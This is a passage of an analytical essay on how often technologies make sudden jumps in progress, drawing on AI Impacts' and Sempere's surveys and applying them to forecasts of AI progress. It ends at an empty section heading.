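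Jumps also tend to come with a change in the rate of growth. By Grace's rough count, 15 of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Superconductors, for example, lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. For decades the record for that temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year, and a widely accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above roughly 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected superconductor, a ceramic, at around that limit. A related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, passed 90 kelvin the next year, and from then on the record rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year.

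If this pattern is real, a jump is a warning that more fast progress is coming. But the method produces some of the pattern by itself. If the superconductor record had started to climb by 5.7 kelvin a year without any jump, the first year's gain would have equaled almost 14 years of progress at the old rate, and the method would have counted it as a discontinuity of about 13 years. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it.

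### The missile that had to be fast

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Until then, planes were the fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic, and the record in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* was 288 knots. The missile probably averaged around 10,000 knots. By Grace's rough calculation, it cut the time from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

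Nobody knows the missile's exact speed, but this hardly matters, because a slow missile could not have crossed the ocean. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, travels a distance

R = 2u² / g

where *u* is its horizontal speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The shortest crossing is about 1,600 miles, or 2,600 kilometres, which requires a horizontal speed of around 7,000 knots. To count as a discontinuity of less than 100 years, the missile would have had to fly at under 2,314 knots. At that speed it would have come down after about 290 kilometres, a ninth of the way across.

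The jump was not inevitable. If planes had improved as quickly as rockets, they might have been flying at thousands of knots by the time a missile could reach another continent, and the record would have risen smoothly. The jump required rockets to be improving faster than planes and a minimum range that only a very fast rocket could cover. Both conditions were visible in advance. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted that weapons delivery would jump once rockets were fast enough to travel between continents.

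Planes had made a similar jump past ships in June 1919, when the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic produced a 351-year jump in the transatlantic speed record. Planes had been getting faster for 16 years, but that progress entered the record only when one could make the crossing without stopping. The Wright brothers' first aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts also studied the record for airspeed over any distance, where progress was steadier. Between 1903 and 1976, that record had only one discontinuity of more than ten years, in 1956.

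### The ship whose jump depends on the curve

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's passenger ship, the *Great Eastern*, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships because there was no long record for ships in general. Warships are a reasonable substitute because three years before the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship in the world was only slightly bigger than the largest warship. If warships were growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years early by tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years early by weight.

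But the warships fit another curve better. Their tonnage *T* followed a hyperbola, in which 1/T³ falls in a straight line:

1/T³ = c(t* − t)

Here *c* is a constant and *t** is about 1869, the year in which the line reaches zero and the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. From 1858, this curve predicts ships of any size within 11 years, so no ship that year could have been more than 11 years early by tonnage. The *Great Eastern* was 11 years early by tonnage and about 13 by weight.

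The hyperbola makes it nearly impossible to tell a big jump from an enormous one. A ship *k* times the expected size is early by

(t* − t)(1 − 1/k³)

years. In 1858, a ship of twice the expected tonnage would have been 9.6 years early, and one a thousand times larger would still have been only 11 years early. The smaller figure therefore doesn't show that the *Great Eastern* was ordinary. The change of curve also eliminates every discontinuity in the warships themselves, which had eleven in tonnage and six in weight when the researchers assumed linear or exponential growth.

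Neither curve deserves much trust for ship size. The hyperbola fits the past better, but its forecast failed almost immediately because it predicted infinitely large ships in 1869. The exponential forecast was too slow, and warships kept exceeding it. For nuclear weapons, by contrast, the discontinuity was still more than 3,000 years when AI Impacts tried a straight line or an exponential curve that left out early gunpowder.

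Nuño Sempere, who studied the *Great Eastern* independently in *Discontinuous Progress*, describes it as a jump of about 40 years in length. The ship was slightly less than twice as long as earlier ships. The figure may come from the 41 years that passed before anyone built a longer ship. If so, it measures how long others took to catch up. This measure doesn't require choosing a curve, but it can only be calculated decades afterwards, and it depends on whether anyone wanted to catch up. Few did at first, because the *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure. A voyage to America brought in $120,000 when the company had expected $700,000. In 1864 the owners sold the ship for laying cable, and it later laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable, another of the ten large jumps.

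### Famous inventions that did not jump

Penicillin is one of the most celebrated discoveries in medicine, and it quickly became the preferred treatment for syphilis. Grace (2015) asks in *Penicillin and syphilis* whether it broke with earlier progress or was just an excellent discovery that followed a slightly less excellent one. AI Impacts' later case study, *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020), considers four measures of success against syphilis and finds no clear discontinuity of more than ten years in any of them.

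American deaths from syphilis fell quickly in the 1940s, but the sharpest departure from the earlier trend, equal to five years of progress, came around 1940, before penicillin was widely available. In June 1942 there was still only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten people. Reported cases fell by about 80 percent over fifteen years, and the biggest change in any one year equaled only four years of earlier progress. The four-year figure is weak evidence because it relies on just three years of data from before penicillin was mass-produced.

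Penicillin was also not clearly better at curing patients who completed their treatment. Doctors had reported cure rates above 90 percent with arsenic and bismuth, while an early figure for penicillin was 85 percent. But the older treatment took about a year and could be dangerous, so perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days. Multiplying these rates gives a cure rate of about 23 percent among patients who started the older drugs, compared with 85 percent for penicillin. On that metric, penicillin may well have been a jump. AI Impacts doubts it, because the arsenic drug introduced in 1910 was already a huge advance over mercury, but nobody has the yearly figures to check. The lack of a discontinuity in syphilis deaths is therefore much weaker evidence about the drug's effectiveness than about deaths.

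AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that Whitney's gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend in pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day. AI Impacts didn't count this jump as robust, because most of the productivity claims are second-hand and the credible ones describe improved copies rather than Whitney's original. Two earlier machines, a foot-powered gin recorded in 1747 and Joseph Eve's mill gin of 1788, look like jumps of over a thousand years each, but AI Impacts suspects that it is missing earlier records that would fill the gaps. American cotton production was already growing rapidly before Whitney's gin and continued on much the same path afterwards, and some growers were still using foot gins about sixty years later.

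Other well-known inventions also changed the pace of progress without a clear jump. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, but the data points are up to a century apart and equally large departures from the trend appear in nearby centuries. The two trends in AI were also smooth. Chess programs were never more than about four years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, although that trend was based on just two earlier years of results.

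### Why 32 percent is at most an upper bound

People sent AI Impacts suggestions of technologies they thought had jumped, some hoping to be paid for them. AI Impacts then picked the metrics that seemed most likely to show a jump. Both steps make the share of trends with jumps higher than it would be in a random selection. AI Impacts therefore describes 32 percent as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends contain a large robust discontinuity.

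How loose this upper bound is depends on how well the contributors could spot a jump. Nobody has measured how much more likely a trend with a large robust jump was to enter the collection than one without. If it was three times as likely, the earlier formula for selective memory implies that 32 percent in the collection would mean about 14 percent in the population. If it was ten times as likely, the share in the population would be 4.5 percent.

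The bound isn't strict either, because the researchers may have missed some jumps. They studied many trends for only part of their history, left out data points when the earlier record was too thin, and never finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions. Correcting for these gaps could raise the estimated share, though probably by less than correcting for the selection would lower it. The share also depends on the length of the records, because a trend tracked for 4,000 years has had many more chances to jump than one that began in 1984.

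The same selection affects the patterns within the collection. Product features may really jump more often than other metrics, or people may just be better at noticing when they do. A record-breaking ship or tower is easy to recognise as a jump, while a sudden fall in the cost of an industrial process might go unnoticed outside the industry. Grace raises this possibility and says the project still lacked a more random sample of trends. A later survey of fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list was an attempt to fill that gap.

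## A sample of fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list

To avoid AI Impacts' selection bias, a survey had to use a group of technologies that somebody had compiled for another reason. The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, took fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list called "History of technology".

The volunteers who compiled the list were probably not thinking about sudden jumps. The list includes roller coasters, condoms, portable gas stoves and even perpetual motion machines. Sempere read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever made a sudden jump and how big it was.

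| Did it jump? | Big | Medium | Small | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11 | 5 | 3 | 19 |
| Maybe | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Probably not | | | | 18 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 11 | 50 |

Twelve of the fifty technologies, or 24 percent, had big jumps: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. If the fifty were a random draw from all technologies, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share would run from about 14 to 37 percent.

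Sempere calls the list "mostly random" but accepts that its editors may favour technologies that come easily to mind or belong to the English-speaking world. The entries also overlap. Cars, diesel cars, motorcycles and internal combustion engines each count separately, as do rockets and spaceflight. Radio's jump counts as "big" partly because transistors made sets much cheaper than vacuum tubes had, and the transistor has its own entry. Sempere dates both jumps to 1957, so they are hardly independent.

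### Verdicts without measurements

Sempere chose not to limit the sample to technologies with good data. AI Impacts could study only metrics that somebody had recorded, and those may jump more or less often than unrecorded ones. Judging every technology on the list avoids this problem but makes the verdicts hard to check.

According to the glass entry in Sempere's database, a bottle-making machine introduced in 1905 cut the cost of a gross of bottles from $1.80 to between 10 and 12 cents, at least a fifteenfold fall. Sempere rated the jump in glass "medium" and the jump in radar "big". The radar entry gives no figures, and the rating is based on extremely fast development during the war. Both ratings may be right, but "big" does not correspond to a specific number of years of progress.

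The verdicts also refer to different kinds of progress. Aluminium suddenly became much cheaper, cars became much faster to produce, and people began using much more petroleum. A field gets a "yes" if Sempere noticed a jump on any measure. If each field had eight independent metrics, like the cotton gin's, a 3.4 percent chance of a big jump on each would be enough for 24 percent of fields to have one.

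Some of the negative verdicts are shaky too. Seven of the 18 entries marked "probably not" mention a possible exception, such as the jet engine under internal combustion engines or the automatic switchboard under telephones. The negative verdict on chromatography, a way of separating chemical mixtures, is closer to "don't know", because Sempere says he knows little about it and that any of its new types could have been a jump.

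### From 24 percent to 8

Sempere also estimated how many of the twelve big jumps would count as large robust discontinuities by AI Impacts' standard. AI Impacts had found such discontinuities in 32 percent of its trends, so Sempere assumed that about a third of the twelve would survive a similar investigation, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8 percent. Sempere suspected that this standard was too strict, because a real jump can fail it if the data are poor, and objected that the fall in book prices after Gutenberg had not qualified. The estimated share of technologies that make a big jump therefore ranges from 8 percent to 24 percent, the figure if all twelve count.

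In the comments on Sempere's post, an AI Impacts researcher explained how the two projects relate. AI Impacts used quick research to narrow people's suggestions down to strong candidates, then gathered data and picked out the large robust jumps. The 32 percent is the share of strong candidates that were found to have such jumps. Sempere's 24 percent is roughly the share of all technologies that would become strong candidates. Multiplying the two gives 7.7 percent, or about 4 in 50.

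AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's fifty technologies. Sempere had rated seven of them big and the eighth a medium "maybe". AI Impacts had found jumps in three, all large and robust. Leaving out the "maybe", that is three out of seven, or 43 percent. Applying this rate to Sempere's twelve big jumps would give about five large robust ones and raise the estimate from 8 to 10 percent. The share of AI Impacts' case studies with a large robust jump was also 43 percent, and case studies are more comparable to Sempere's fields than single trends are.

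Sempere replied that eight cases are too few to conclude much from. If the true rate were 32 percent, there would be a 28 percent chance of finding exactly two jumps among eight and a 27 percent chance of finding exactly three, so three looked about right. But three out of eight is also consistent with very different rates, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 76 percent. The shared cases are also ones AI Impacts had thought worth investigating, so the other five big jumps might do worse.

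### How long technologies wait to jump

A later version of the table, Sempere's *Techprior database broad vs specific categories* (2020), adds the year of each big jump. The average wait from a technology's first mention to its jump was 1,055 years, which implies a rate of about 0.1 percent a year. Sempere distrusted this figure because some of the histories are so long. For instance, people used petroleum as asphalt around 2000 BC, but the database dates its jump to 1850.

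Sempere therefore counted years from 1750, or from the technology's start if that was later. This excluded printing, which jumped in 1450. The other eleven technologies jumped after 13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163 years, an average of 88. From these figures, Sempere estimated the chance of a jump at roughly 1 percent a year.

This rate describes only technologies that did jump, as Sempere acknowledged. The other 38 technologies had years in which they could have jumped and did not, and those years belong in the calculation too. Statisticians call such unfinished waits censored. If the chance of a jump is the same every year, the usual estimate is

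yearly rate = number of jumps / total years of waiting, finished or not

The eleven waits that ended in a big jump total 969 years. The database also has start dates for most of the technologies without a big jump, and other early dates can fill the gaps. Counting from 1750 or their start, whichever is later, to 2020, these 38 technologies add about 8,560 years without a big jump. The rate for all technologies is then 11 big jumps in 9,529 years, or about 0.12 percent a year, roughly a tenth of the rate for only those that had a big jump. Counting from 1850 instead raises the rate only to about 0.17 percent.

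Even for the eleven technologies that jumped, the 88-year average is weak evidence of how quickly jumps come. By 2020, they had existed for 183 years on average, again counting from 1750 at the earliest. If each had jumped in a random year of its history, the average wait would have been about 92 years. So the 88-year figure mostly reflects how long ago the technologies began, and it would have been much the same if jumps were ten times rarer.

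Sempere calculated a rate for all technologies differently, multiplying the 1 percent by a 10 percent chance that a technology ever makes a large robust jump. This gives 0.1 percent a year. The 0.12 percent figure covers all the big jumps, and if only a third of those are large and robust, the rate comparable to Sempere's is about 0.04 percent.

The dates are also uncertain. Radio's 65-year wait ends with cheap transistor sets, but the database lists Marconi's pioneering work as a possible earlier jump, which would shorten the wait to a few years. Sempere also doubted that the chance of a jump is constant, since technologies might need some minimum time to develop. None of the big jumps falls between 1450 and 1850, and all eleven in the calculation happened between 1850 and 1984.

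### Broad and narrow fields

The AI Impacts researcher also worried that some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover many technologies, while others, such as condoms, cover few. Even if jumps are rare, a broad field may well contain one, so the share of fields with a jump could be much higher than the share of individual technologies with one.

Sempere checked this by sorting the fifty into broad and narrower fields, partly by whether a field had more than one broad subcategory and partly by intuition. Sempere reported percentages, which correspond to these counts:

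| Size of jump | Broad fields | Narrower fields |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 5 | 7 |
| Medium | 6 | 3 |
| Small | 3 | 8 |
| Probably none | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 21 | 29 |

Big jumps were equally common in both groups, at 24 percent. Medium jumps were more common in broad fields, which had six of the nine, but if breadth made no difference, chance would put at least that many there about one time in ten.

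The equal share of big jumps may come from how Sempere judged size. The researcher had noticed that the advances Sempere counted as jumps tended to change a whole field rather than one corner of it. A breakthrough in one kind of robot might not count as a big jump for robotics, but it would if that kind of robot had its own entry. Sempere similarly suggested that a broad field has more places where a jump can happen, but each one moves the field less, and that it may be easier to improve candle making by 1 percent than aviation. Broad fields may also attract more talent and money. The groups differ in so many ways that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of breadth.

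### Does enough detail make every jump disappear?

Another commenter thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was almost useless, arguing that a historian with enough archives, hindsight and variables can make nearly anything look continuous. The number of coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve, but the pandemic still didn't feel gradual. It also helps little if a few specialists could watch some number climb for years without knowing that it would matter. The commenter proposed asking instead whether a change was sudden for other large groups and their decision-making, and gave the example of how progress in large ships looked to the Aztecs.

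Sempere answered that the survey had not smoothed jumps away like this. Radar improved through several versions during the Second World War, but Sempere still called it a big jump because progress was so fast. It also passed the commenter's test, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies used radar. Sempere added that if the survey had smoothed some jumps away, 24 percent would be a lower bound.

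That last claim holds only if the mistakes are all in the same direction. Sempere warned in the original post that someone interested in jumps might see too many of them. The commenter's question about other groups is a good one, but a survey would need different evidence to answer it, such as how long rivals or governments had to react.

### A second opinion on the twelve

Sempere later shared the verdicts under a transcript in which Christiano, Ngo and colleagues discussed technological forecasting. One of the participants thought 24 percent was a reasonable figure for the share of fields that make a big jump at some point. The participant accepted seven of the twelve cases as jumps, with varying confidence: aviation, nuclear weapons, spaceflight, PCR, printing, rockets and aluminium. To the participant, radar and radio looked more like fast but continuous progress, and it was unclear what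 had jumped in petroleum. A jump in the speed of car production seemed unsurprising to the participant because few people had yet tried to improve it.

The participant also rejected the transistor. Sempere had credited its jump to the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern integrated circuits possible. Early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the existing type, and most of their advantages came after decades of further work. Another commenter pointed out that the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew at almost the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention. Sempere replied that MOSFETs were much better for making circuits smaller. Here too, whether the technology counts as a jump depends on the metric, and the database does not specify which to use.

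Counting only the seven accepted cases would lower the share from 24 to 14 percent. But this check is weak, because the participant knew little about most of these fields and had not read most of the Wikipedia articles. It also covered only the cases that Sempere had called big, so it could remove jumps but not add any. Cryptography, for example, may deserve a higher rating than the "medium" Sempere gave it for the one-time pad. A commenter pointed instead to the Diffie–Hellman key exchange of 1976, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key even if someone is listening.

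Sempere suggested pooling many people's assessments, and the AI Impacts researcher liked the idea of seeing whether similar investigations converge. A proper test would need a second person to judge all fifty technologies without seeing Sempere's answers.

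## What the counts of sudden jumps imply for AI progress

AI Impacts had not finished counting historical jumps in technology when it used the count to argue that AI will probably improve without one. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) introduced the group's collection of reasons to expect a jump around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly what a human mind can. In that collection, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts first estimates how likely a jump would be for any technology, then considers whether AGI is different. It put the default chance very low because it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years at the time.

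AI Impacts also relied on the rarity of large jumps in many of its replies to arguments that AGI is special. Some people expect a jump because a company that has built one AGI can quickly run thousands of copies. AI Impacts answers that this is true of all software, so if copying caused jumps, we would see them everywhere. Others argue that self-driving cars can't replace human drivers until they match them at every part of driving. By then the cars may be far better at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety will jump. AI Impacts answers that new methods often replace old ones, yet large jumps are still rare.

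These replies depend on the claim that jumps are rare, which AI Impacts' own count later weakened. By 2020, AI Impacts had found a large, robust jump in 12 of its 38 trends. The researchers had looked for trends that might contain one, so the result doesn't show that jumps are common, but the 2018 description of the base rate as "extremely low" was too confident.

In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere starts from a chance of about 10 percent that a technology ever makes a large robust jump, and a 1 percent chance per year if it does. Sempere raises these to 30 percent and 2 percent for AI, which increases the chance of a jump within ten years from about 1 percent to 5.5 percent. Moving from 10 to 30 percent multiplies the odds by almost four, a large change to base on what Sempere calls an unprincipled adjustment from forecasting experience. One possible reason Sempere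 gives is that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, may have been a jump, but several commenters disputed that. The yearly rates are also probably too high, since Sempere derived them only from technologies that did jump.

### Two readings of the same history

In the 2021 conversations under which Sempere shared his verdicts, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and argued that progress would be gradual. His main argument was that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so if many people are trying, somebody will build the worse version first. On this view, bridges and AI only need to be alike in that people work hard to improve them. Carl Shulman added that when thousands of people contribute to a field, their separate ideas tend to average out into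 steady progress. A huge leap in algorithms just as AI began to speed up its own development would therefore be an extra coincidence.

Yudkowsky thought bridge lengths had nothing to do with AI progress. Rob Bensinger, who took a similar view, asked about an undiscovered algorithm that could do science as well as people without enormous computing power. Bensinger is right that we can't learn from bridges which algorithms exist, because that is a fact about computation. But the history of bridges can still be evidence about how people search, and whether people tend to find a crude version of something before a good one. That is useful for estimating how AI research will go, but it is weak evidence about how much one particular discovery would change.

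Both sides cited the Wright brothers as evidence. Yudkowsky argued that earlier machines didn't fly, then one did, and nobody could have predicted this from the history of travel. In Christiano's view, as Ajeya Cotra explained it, the first aircraft was a poor prototype that mattered little until decades of investment had improved it, and AI has already had its equivalent. AI Impacts' data partly support both views. The 1903 flight did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic, but after sixteen years of improvement, an aircraft broke that record by a margin equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

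Rohin Shah, the participant who had reviewed Sempere's twelve big jumps, accepted a 24 percent chance of a jump at some point in a field's history. For AI he went below 5 percent, before allowing for the chance that the whole approach was wrong. The disputed jump would have to happen near human-level ability, and that requirement alone makes it much less likely. If a field has a 24 percent chance of one jump, equally likely in any year of a century, the chance that it falls in a particular five-year period is only 1.2 percent. The jump would also have to be far larger than most on Sempere's list. In addition, people had been working on AI for sixty years, and Shah knew of nothing comparable to the new physics behind the atomic bomb.

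But a milestone is more likely to fall within a jump than that calculation suggests, because each jump contains so much progress. Large robust jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in the average trend AI Impacts studied. By that measure, a starting estimate of the chance that a jump carries AI past human level should be closer to 14 percent than 1 percent. The 14 percent figure is too high for technologies in general, though, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

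### The ruler problem

All these counts rely on years of past progress as the measure of a jump, and this works badly for a field that moves as fast as AI. If a metric doubles every *d* years, a sudden *k*-fold improvement is worth

D = d × log₂ k

years. The same 30-fold improvement can therefore be a large jump or too small to record:

| Previous growth | A 30-fold jump in years of progress | Improvement needed for a ten-year jump |
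|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 115 | 1.3-fold |
| Doubling every two years | 9.8 | 32-fold |
| Doubling every year | 4.9 | 1,024-fold |
| Doubling every four months | 1.6 | about a billion-fold |

Suppose the best AI system can complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, and that this length doubles every four months. If the next system could complete tasks that take 360 hours, or nine working weeks, most people would call that a sudden jump. But it equals only about 20 months of progress at the earlier rate, and AI Impacts requires ten years of progress for even a moderate discontinuity. To meet that threshold, the new system would have to complete tasks that take a person more than six million years of full-time work.

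When an AI metric improves quickly, the absence of ten-year jumps is little evidence of smooth progress, and the historical base rate is hard to apply to it.

Years are still a sensible unit for measuring how much earlier something arrived than people expected. If AI that can do nine weeks' work arrives 20 months early, a government that was counting on those months to prepare has lost all of them. How much that matters depends on how long the preparations take, and faster AI progress doesn't make passing a law any quicker. For AI, a jump of some months should be compared with the time people need to respond, rather than with a threshold AI Impacts set for ships and bridges.

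### What AI's own trends show

The older AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jump equal to ten years' worth of progress. AI Impacts first estimated that chess programs jumped by just over five years' worth in 2007, but its later case study found less than that.

Newer tests find faster growth and at most small jumps. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four AI metrics and checked how well each predicted later results. Three metrics had accelerated: an index of general ability, the length of tasks that AI can complete, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit for these was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. The fourth metric, in which models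 get five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Several smoothly accelerating curves, which contain no jump, also fitted the three metrics well. Whether the metrics show a jump therefore depends partly on the curve chosen, as it did with the *Great Eastern*. The three metrics also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and companies can easily train models to improve.

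In September 2026, Epoch AI published updated trend lines for its general index, showing a rise of 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year with them. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the new line stood about 4.7 points above the old one, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. The faster growth soon mattered more than this initial gap. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was almost three years ahead of the old line but only about two weeks ahead of the new one. None of the thirteen reasoning models that set a record was more than about six weeks ahead of the new line, although Epoch AI had fitted the line to those same models. The date of the change is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up* placed it in April 2024, before the first reasoning models came out.

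The mathematics data stop in April 2026 at the latest, so they cannot show whether AI's mathematical ability jumped later that year. A proof of a famous problem would not be enough to show a jump either, because it takes the problem from unsolved to solved in one step. AI Impacts did not count such changes from zero, since every new thing begins with one. A better test would be to track what share of a fixed list of open problems each new model can solve.

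Task length is also hard to test for sudden jumps because the estimates are imprecise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how many hours a human expert needs, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That was twice the figure for the previous leader, released two months earlier. If task length doubles every four months, the new model was two months early. But METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even if the older model's figure were exact, Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from three months late to a year early.

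METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR had in August 2026. A jump beyond that length could easily go unnoticed, or a measurement error could look like one. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

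### Jumps in metrics, spending and effects

People often treat three questions as one: whether a performance metric jumped, whether investment jumped, and whether the effects on the world jumped. The dispute over GPT-3 was partly about the first two. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), ten times as many as the largest earlier model, which Microsoft had introduced four months before. The largest models had grown about elevenfold over the previous year, so GPT-3 was seven or eight months ahead of that trend in size.

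One commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* argued that OpenAI had seen language models improve predictably with size and had simply paid for a bigger one, so any jump was in spending. Another replied that several of AI Impacts' historical jumps had also come from sudden spending, and that a model could follow the trend in predicting text while improving suddenly at common sense or writing code. The second commenter still thought GPT-3 probably wasn't a jump in any strategically important ability.

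The distinction helps with forecasting because budgets can be easier to foresee than discoveries. The first commenter imagined a secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It would cost about $1 trillion, when the largest known projects cost around $100 million. At the rate AI projects were then growing, even this 10,000-fold increase would have equaled slightly less than four years of progress. The commenter took this as a reason to expect no large jump in investment, but the example is also an extreme case of the ruler problem.

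A technology's effects can jump even when a metric of its performance rises smoothly, as when slowly improving boats become able to reach the next island. AI Impacts thinks competition usually prevents this. If guns were a hundred times more useful above a certain bullet speed, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach it. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in value for money. This argument assumes that people can anticipate the threshold and know what crossing it would achieve, which may not be true of a new AI ability.

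All three questions apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit software flaws. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The trend went back only to early 2025, so it was hardly long-established, but the next leading model was also well above it. By July, Epoch AI thought that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol looked like a break in the trend (*OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

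The effects looked even more sudden. At 21 notable organizations, recorded serious software flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching. In curl, a heavily checked program that people had already examined with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So the ability to exploit flaws clearly jumped ahead of its short trend, while the ability to find them may have improved much less.

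Seven months is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it could be a long time for people defending software. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, developers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcaster Wiblin warns that straight lines on graphs don't rule out huge jumps in practical impact.

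### Which claims the base rate changes

The counts are evidence against both the view that technology never jumps and the view that a jump in AI should be expected by default. Someone who predicts a large jump on an AI metric named in advance should start from Sempere's figure of about 10 percent, or lower, and then give a reason specific to AI. They should also state the jump's size as a multiple or in months, because a century of progress means little in a fast field. A prediction that at least one AI metric will jump needs much less support, because there are many metrics.

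AI Impacts suggested that a single group could arguably gain a decisive advantage over everyone else only if there were a large, sudden jump in progress, so the rarity of such jumps makes that outcome less likely. This inference is weaker in a fast-moving field, where a lead of a year or two can mean a large difference in ability.

The counts do not show how fast AI will improve without a jump. If AI speeds up AI research, progress could become extremely rapid even though each step might be only slightly faster than the last. AI Impacts accepted that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity. It doubted that the loop would become so powerful, mainly because feedback loops are common and rarely do. That is a claim about the population of feedback loops, which neither AI Impacts nor Sempere counted.

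There is now some direct evidence about this loop. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI probably caused much of the acceleration but has no decisive evidence. A year at 1.9 times the old pace would put a metric about eleven months ahead of its earlier trend without any jump. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's broader estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier, and they now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027.

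If METR is right, the historical rates are also becoming less relevant to AI. Sempere noted that the 30 percent estimate might apply only while humans do the research, and humans did the research behind every technology on the list.

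## Improvement rates measured from performance records and patents

AI Impacts and Sempere counted departures from a trend, but their counts provide little information about how fast technologies improve the rest of the time. Other researchers have measured yearly improvement rates for many technologies, first from records of cost and performance and later from patents. The spread of those rates gives some idea of how unusual AI's speed is. Past errors in forecasts based on these rates are also known.

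### Sixty-two cost records

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six proposed laws of progress on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, for a product whose unit stayed the same.

Nagy and colleagues compared the laws by hindcasting, which meant fitting each law to the data up to some past year and checking its forecasts against what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly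 that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

The two laws nearly tied because production of almost every technology grew exponentially. If cost falls at a continuous rate *m* while cumulative production grows at a continuous rate *g*, both laws describe the same curve:

cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−m/g)

With *m* at 10 percent and *g* at 30 percent, each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by about 21 percent, and nobody could tell from the data whether time or production was responsible. The difference matters for AI, where spending has grown very fast. If Wright's law is the better guide, AI progress would slow when growth in effort slowed, whereas under Moore's law it would continue. Data on technologies whose production shrank would help distinguish the two laws, but the database has few of them.

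### A random walk with drift

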